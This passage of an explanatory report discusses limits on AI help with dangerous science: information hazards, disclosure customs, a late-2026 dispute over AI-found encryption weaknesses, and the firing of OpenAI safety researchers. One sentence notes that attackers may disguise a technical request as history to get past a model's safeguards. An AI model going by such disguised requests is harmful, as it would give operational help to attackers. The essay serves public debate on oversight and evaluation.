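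Although DeepSeek was the most open of the three models in this case, it was the most restrictive of the three models compared on political refusals. A scientist who switches to it for help with a virus may get worse answers about politics. Competition lets users get around any one company's limits, but it does not guarantee them a model that is open on every subject.

### Narrower limits

Developers could reduce the conflict with free inquiry considerably without removing their safeguards:

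- Block operational help and leave topics open. A model should be able to discuss the history, ethics, law and general science of a dangerous pathogen while refusing to plan or troubleshoot work that would make it more harmful. The boundary will sometimes be unclear, and an attacker may disguise a technical request as history, so developers should judge what an answer would let someone do and not which words the question contains.
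- Tell users when a safeguard has changed their answer. Fable 5 tells them when a weaker model has taken over, but Anthropic also weakened its help to some AI researchers without telling them. Notice does help an attacker to probe the boundary. A company can limit that risk by naming the broad category and keeping the exact trigger secret, and it can watch for accounts that keep testing it. Secret changes to answers are harder to defend, because users may mistake a deliberately poor answer for the best one available.
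- Publish the blocked categories, with examples of permitted questions and a dated record of every change. People could then see whether a category was growing and argue about it. If a government asked for the change, the company should disclose that too, unless the law forbids it.
- Allow appeals to a person who understands the field, with a deadline. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's post and to handle complaints under human supervision. Its rules were not designed for chatbot refusals, but AI companies could adopt the same practice voluntarily. The Lassa researcher could then have pointed to the government's call for vaccines and asked for access for that project. Appeals would do less for a student with a single question, who is unlikely to wait for a decision, so they cannot make up for a category that is too broad.

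## How can the public judge a danger whose details are withheld?

A company can publish the list of subjects its model refuses to discuss, but it may be unable to publish its reasons. Suppose testers find that a model can guide a beginner past a difficult step in making a pathogen. The most convincing evidence would be a transcript of the conversation, but publishing it could help an attacker. The public therefore has to trust whoever holds the transcript, usually the company that sells the model or a government agency that wants the restriction.

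### Information hazards

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified information hazards, the dangers of spreading true information. Three of the kinds he distinguished matter most for AI misuse:

- Data hazards: specific details, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- Idea hazards: a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable person could work them out.
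- Attention hazards: facts that are already public, but whose importance an attacker might miss until someone points it out.

Blacking out details deals with the first kind but does little about the other two, because nobody can warn the public of a danger without mentioning it. One of the 11 biosecurity specialists in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* gives an example from the early 1940s, when the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was as sensitive as its design.

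Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the right amount of openness about dangerous information depends on who might misuse it. This is one reason they reject the common view that openness simply trades safety for scientific progress. If the likely attackers are a few state laboratories, they have probably already discovered any fact that is easy to find, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. But if there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may be unable to discover the same fact on their own.

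Openness and secrecy can both backfire. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan began developing biological weapons after a treaty against them suggested that Western powers thought they were useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own bioweapons programme. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from attackers, but also from most scientists who might have developed a treatment. The secrecy also made a mistake harder to find. When other laboratories eventually examined the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

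Two other cases were harder to judge. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mice found that an altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated animals, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Their paper may have given attackers an idea, but defenders also learned from it that a vaccine might not be enough, and it prompted work on drugs. Ten years later a Dutch virologist announced that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals in the laboratory. An American advisory board recommended against publishing that work and a similar study. Publication might help someone make a dangerous strain, but without it health officials might not know which mutations to look for in wild birds.

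Lewis and colleagues would demand a better reason to publish the mousepox result than the toxin result, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation and the toxin probably could not. They generally advise releasing information in whatever way helps defenders most relative to attackers, which sometimes means publishing everything and sometimes means checking who gets access. They also want scientists to decide before an experiment begins whether to release its result, because a public quarrel over releasing a finished result shows attackers what to look for.

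### Patching software and protecting people

A security researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the details after a fixed period, such as the 90 days that Google's Project Zero allows. Publication lets other researchers check the finding, and the custom works because the maker can write a fix.

Biosecurity researchers have nobody equivalent to notify. A new vaccine can take years to develop and distribute, and the information may never become safe, so researchers tend to withhold hazardous details indefinitely, mostly on their own judgement. American policy since 1985 has been to keep fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it, which offers little guidance on options between the two. One specialist who works in government told 80,000 Hours that officials can pass a worrying finding to someone able to act on it, while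 academics often have no safe way to do so.

Withholding details also leaves careless people uninformed. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Sam Weiss Evans describes drug-discovery researchers who had worked on toxicity for years before an invitation to a security conference led them to consider that their software could design weapons. They then found that it could propose 40,000 probably lethal molecules in under six hours. Evans argues that controls based on lists of known pathogens will miss dangers like this one because they focus mostly on research that officials already know to be risky.

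AI strains both customs. In computer security, models now find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them, and they have begun to find weaknesses that no software maker can patch alone. A weakness of that kind, such as one in the mathematics of encryption, is more like a pathogen than an ordinary bug.

| | Software flaw | Dangerous biology | Weakness in the mathematics of encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
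| Who can fix it | The software's maker | Vaccine and drug developers, if a remedy is possible | Everyone who uses that encryption, by switching to another kind |
| How long a fix takes | Days to months | Often years | Often years |
| What stays exposed afterwards | Devices whose owners have not installed the fix | People the remedy has not reached | Messages that spies have already recorded |
| Custom | Publish by a deadline | Withhold hazardous details | Unsettled |

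Biologists have relied partly on obscurity to keep dangerous details from the public. Lewis and colleagues note that scientists can describe a result in jargon that only professionals understand, and that papers seldom convey the practical skill needed to repeat the work. A chatbot can explain the jargon and may supply some of the missing advice, although novices in the 2025 laboratory trial got little practical benefit from such help. An AI company that withholds its test results is also concealing a property of a product used by millions of people, and the public has a stronger claim to know about that than about a laboratory result such as a virus's sequence.

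### The case against secrecy

Critics of secrecy worry first about weak claims. In 2023 several papers warned that open-weight models would help bioterrorists and recommended legal restrictions. Critics complained that some authors proposed legislation on the basis of an experiment that might show a risk, without explaining how much AI added to the total danger or what result would have counted against their conclusions. These critics argued that an organisation that wants laws based on secret evidence should be beyond reproach in its reasoning and funding, and should pay informed opponents to examine the evidence.

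Secrecy can also make people defer to whoever claims to know more. Many of the complaints about this come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put much effort into biosecurity. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe conversations that end when someone says "Info hazard!" and cannot explain why, because the explanation might be hazardous too. A specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours said that a few people had gained a great deal of influence by raising such concerns. Where the specialist could check their reasoning, the specialist found too many errors to justify that much trust.

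Withholding details also harms practical decisions. Suppose biosecurity advocates want governments to stockpile high-grade respirators for 1% of the world's people. At $500 each, 80 million respirators would cost $40 billion, and a finance minister would want to know what sort of attack they are for. If the advocates reply that the scenario is too dangerous to describe, the minister can only trust them or turn them down. Even some people who work on prevention lack the information they need. Another of the specialists says the US government gives firms that screen DNA orders only some of the sequences it considers dangerous.

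Informal conversation also catches mistakes. In 1972 a graduate student told some fellow students about her laboratory's plan to use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into animal cells. A scientist who heard about it warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, about a risk the laboratory had not fully thought through. Crawford and colleagues use the story to show that scientists cannot object to work they never hear about.

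Defenders of secrecy reply that democracies already pass laws on nuclear secrets and spying based partly on intelligence that voters cannot see. Critics respond that governments justified the Iraq war with intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. Both sides can cite past reliance on secret intelligence, so it cannot show that a particular secret claim should be believed.

Usually only part of an argument depends on the withheld details. The case for restricting open-weight models, for example, makes four claims: a model could give dangerous help, its developer could train it to refuse, users could remove that training from downloaded weights, and a restriction would do more good than harm. Only the first may need evidence that is too dangerous to publish. Anyone can examine the other three and look for mistakes without seeing that evidence.

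Defenders of secrecy are also right that publication is irreversible. Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more cautious, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information which clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, and that much of it is safe to share. The report on the laboratory trial of novices included its methods, success rates and uncertainties without teaching anyone to make a weapon. Secrecy is much easier to defend for instructions and specific vulnerabilities than for the size of an effect, the design of a test or the reasons for a policy.

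### The request to pause cryptography research

Events in late 2026 showed how hard it is to judge a withheld discovery. On 16 November, Anthropic privately gave several cryptographers a set of AI-discovered results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the leading "post-quantum" encryption. This encryption is meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption used today.

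Rumours of a much larger breakthrough spread before anyone published. They grew when a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, put up a website that listed 21 members and promised a "forthcoming" statement. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that a researcher at Anthropic had announced the group but described it as independent. The site did not explain how the group would choose cases or whether it had any authority.

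On 30 November Anthropic published the lattice results, and the panel released *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by its Cryptography Incident Review Group. According to the assessment, the new attack would need vastly more computation against the current American standards than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. It recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum encryption. Outside experts had two weeks to examine the evidence before everyone else could read both the evidence and the experts' opinion of it.

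In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) praises this process and blames the panic on people who would not wait. She finds it ironic that observers took the existence of a body meant to communicate calmly as proof of a catastrophe. Her advice to wait was good for the lattice results, but there were other discoveries too.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It revealed that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries affecting encryption now in use. The next day the New York Times reported that weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026),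 the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team in close contact with it.

In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact timelines. Neither confirmed a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

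Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to prepare. But she objects to treating that as a reason to slow discovery, because people come to trust encryption when it survives open attempts to break it. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this does not weaken her argument.

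By 7 December the restrictions under discussion had grown. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources as saying Google had also paused its research. The NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work in the AI industry and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted the effort would fail because foreign companies would continue the research.

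People without the evidence made mistakes in both directions. Some spread rumours of a catastrophe that went well beyond anything the companies confirmed, while others dismissed the rumours as hype and missed a real discovery. The official texts did not help much, because readers had to reconcile them for themselves. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) contrasts the NSA's phrase "significant threat" with a statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two are probably compatible, because the NSA was describing a kind of threat that can be serious without being immediate. In the fuller wording, which Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reproduces, the NSA combines the discoveries with the existing danger from quantum computers and warns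 that adversaries are already storing messages to decrypt later.

The secrecy was also incomplete. The joint statement named no vulnerable system, but the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told readers to assume that the warning covered RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, two of the most widely used kinds. This gave attackers a strong hint about where to look, but independent cryptographers still had nothing to check. The review group assessed only the lattice results, which the companies say are unrelated to the withheld weaknesses.

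The government and the companies made several decisions, and each requires a different amount of trust. An organisation can follow the advice to change its encryption without knowing the secret, because quantum computers were already a good reason to change. Withholding the method for a limited time is normal practice in computer security. A pause in research needs much stronger evidence, since it also stops work that would help defenders. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports one argument for a pause, that China might steal the companies' results. But one of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right and Chinese developers continue the same research, a pause of that length would erase about two-thirds of the American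 lead.

Mandatory clearances would make the secret harder to check. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The public also cannot judge rules it doesn't know about. The June executive order announced classified benchmarks, but VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the NSA's handling of encryption looks sensible.

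### The dismissals at OpenAI

Companies, as well as governments, control what outsiders may learn. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

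The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

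Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about sensitive information, and employees who believe they are protecting the public can still break them. But a company can also apply a reasonable rule more strictly to people who embarrass it. Outsiders would need to know what the researchers told METR, what the policy allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Without those facts, people who confidently take either side are mostly relying on how much they already trusted OpenAI.

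Whoever is right, the dispute could weaken outside evaluation. Evaluators depend on staff to tell them which tests were hard to interpret and which results the company left out. If staff think a frank conversation could get them fired, they will share only what their managers have approved, and the evaluator may never know what is missing. Companies could reduce this danger by agreeing in writing with each evaluator, before testing starts, on what staff may discuss without asking permission.

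### Fear, profit and recklessness

When people cannot examine the evidence, they tend to argue about one another's motives. They say that those who warn of catastrophe are fearmongering, that companies asking for regulation are trying to shut out smaller competitors, and that supporters of open models are reckless with other people's lives.

Each charge is sometimes fair. A company that calls its model dangerous also advertises the model's abilities, and expensive safety rules can favour the firms best able to pay for them. People who publish a model's weights usually bear only a tiny part of the risk if someone misuses it. But a motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Project Glasswing may well have been a public-relations move, as Bruce Schneier called it, but most of the software flaws that outside firms checked were real.

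The motive behind a claim affects how much weight it deserves when nobody can check it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The company would announce a danger 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because the announcement attracts attention. Its announcement should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 27%. If an independent evaluator would raise the alarm 90% of the time when the danger is real and only 10% of the time when it is not, its warning should raise the same 20% estimate to about 69%. Readers who suspect the company's motives therefore have good reason to want an independent test, but little reason to conclude that there is no danger.

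The same reasoning applies to people who deny a danger. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to find it safe, and a scientist whose work a classifier blocks has a reason to think the classifier is too strict. Everyone in the debate should disclose such interests and then answer the argument. Saying what evidence would change their minds would also help. Someone who believes AI gives novices little practical help could name the success rate in a new laboratory trial that would convince them otherwise, and someone who fears a disaster could name the result that would reassure them.

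Exaggerating the danger can itself be dangerous. A specialist who spoke to 80,000 Hours argues that stories about a lone attacker killing a billion people from a garage are more likely to inspire such a person than an honest account of the years of expensive and probably unsuccessful work involved. Lewis and colleagues' example of al-Qaeda gives this some support. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, but an exaggerated story can have the same effect, and it also makes later warnings less credible.

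Accusations of recklessness need equal care. Someone can oppose a restriction without being indifferent to mass murder. They may think that the danger is small, that attackers already have other tools, or that the restriction will mainly hurt defenders. Critics should find out which of these their opponent believes, because each has to be tested with different evidence.

### Checking a claim without spreading it

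Independent evaluators offer the best check if they have access to the model with its safeguards off, the company's raw results as well as its summary, and enough time to look for mistakes. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability, it published success rates, costs and even its own setup error, so readers could criticise the test without learning how to break into a network.

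An evaluator needs more than access to be independent, because one that relies on the company for money or future invitations may soften its conclusions. The evaluator should be able to publish its overall verdict without the company's approval, and the company should be able to object only to specific dangerous details. At least one evaluator should be a known sceptic, since panel members who all come from the same small circle can all make the same mistake. One biosecurity specialist complained to 80,000 Hours that the field relies too much on such groups.

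Redacted reports let the public see part of the evidence. A good redaction removes the hazardous step but keeps the research question, the comparison group, the size of the effect and the uncertainty. It also includes a note on what kind of material is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. Developers could go further than the California and New York laws require by having an outsider who has read the full text confirm that the public version is not misleading.

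Researchers can also publish the design of a study before they run it, including the result that would count as evidence against the danger. This makes it harder to choose a convenient measure afterwards. Recording predictions in advance is just as useful. Because the forecasts for the 2025 laboratory trial are on record, anyone can see that the specialists overestimated how well both groups of novices would do, and especially how much AI would help.

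A company with a secret finding can do something similar with a cryptographic commitment. It writes down the finding, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and runs the whole file through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash. It publishes only the hash. When it later releases the file, anyone can run the same formula and check that the hashes match, which shows that the company has not changed the file. The method proves when the company made a claim, but not that the claim is true. It would still discourage people from boasting about discoveries they had not made.

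The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks AI companies to report their failed attacks on encryption as well as successful ones, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would help engineers choose stronger encryption and show whether a company had searched widely or found a weakness almost at once. It might also save attackers work, though defenders probably gain more. The same approach could work for AI and biology. A developer could report how many experts tried to get dangerous help from a model, for how many hours and how often they failed, while keeping the successful conversations secret.

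Whistleblowers are a last resort for exposing evidence that a company has hidden or misrepresented. California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not cover reports to private evaluators, so it would be of limited help in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. Legislators could extend it to cover reports to approved evaluators, provided the evaluators protect hazardous details as carefully as the company does. Officials who receive such reports also need technical staff who can tell a real danger from a workplace grievance.

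Finally, every secret should have a date on which someone has to justify keeping it. For an ordinary software flaw, the date can be a few months away, and publication can be automatic. For the encryption weaknesses, a first review would make sense in mid-2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved their systems to post-quantum encryption. Some details might have to stay secret after that, because other organisations may take longer and messages that spies have already recorded will still be readable.

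Withheld biological information needs periodic reviews but should not be released automatically, because it can become more dangerous over time. Scientists published the smallpox genome before anyone could cheaply manufacture DNA to order, and nobody can withdraw it now. The people who hold a secret should not conduct the review alone, since they may want to hide an old mistake. An outside panel could read the full evidence, decide whether the original reason for secrecy still applies, and publish its decision and the date of the next review.
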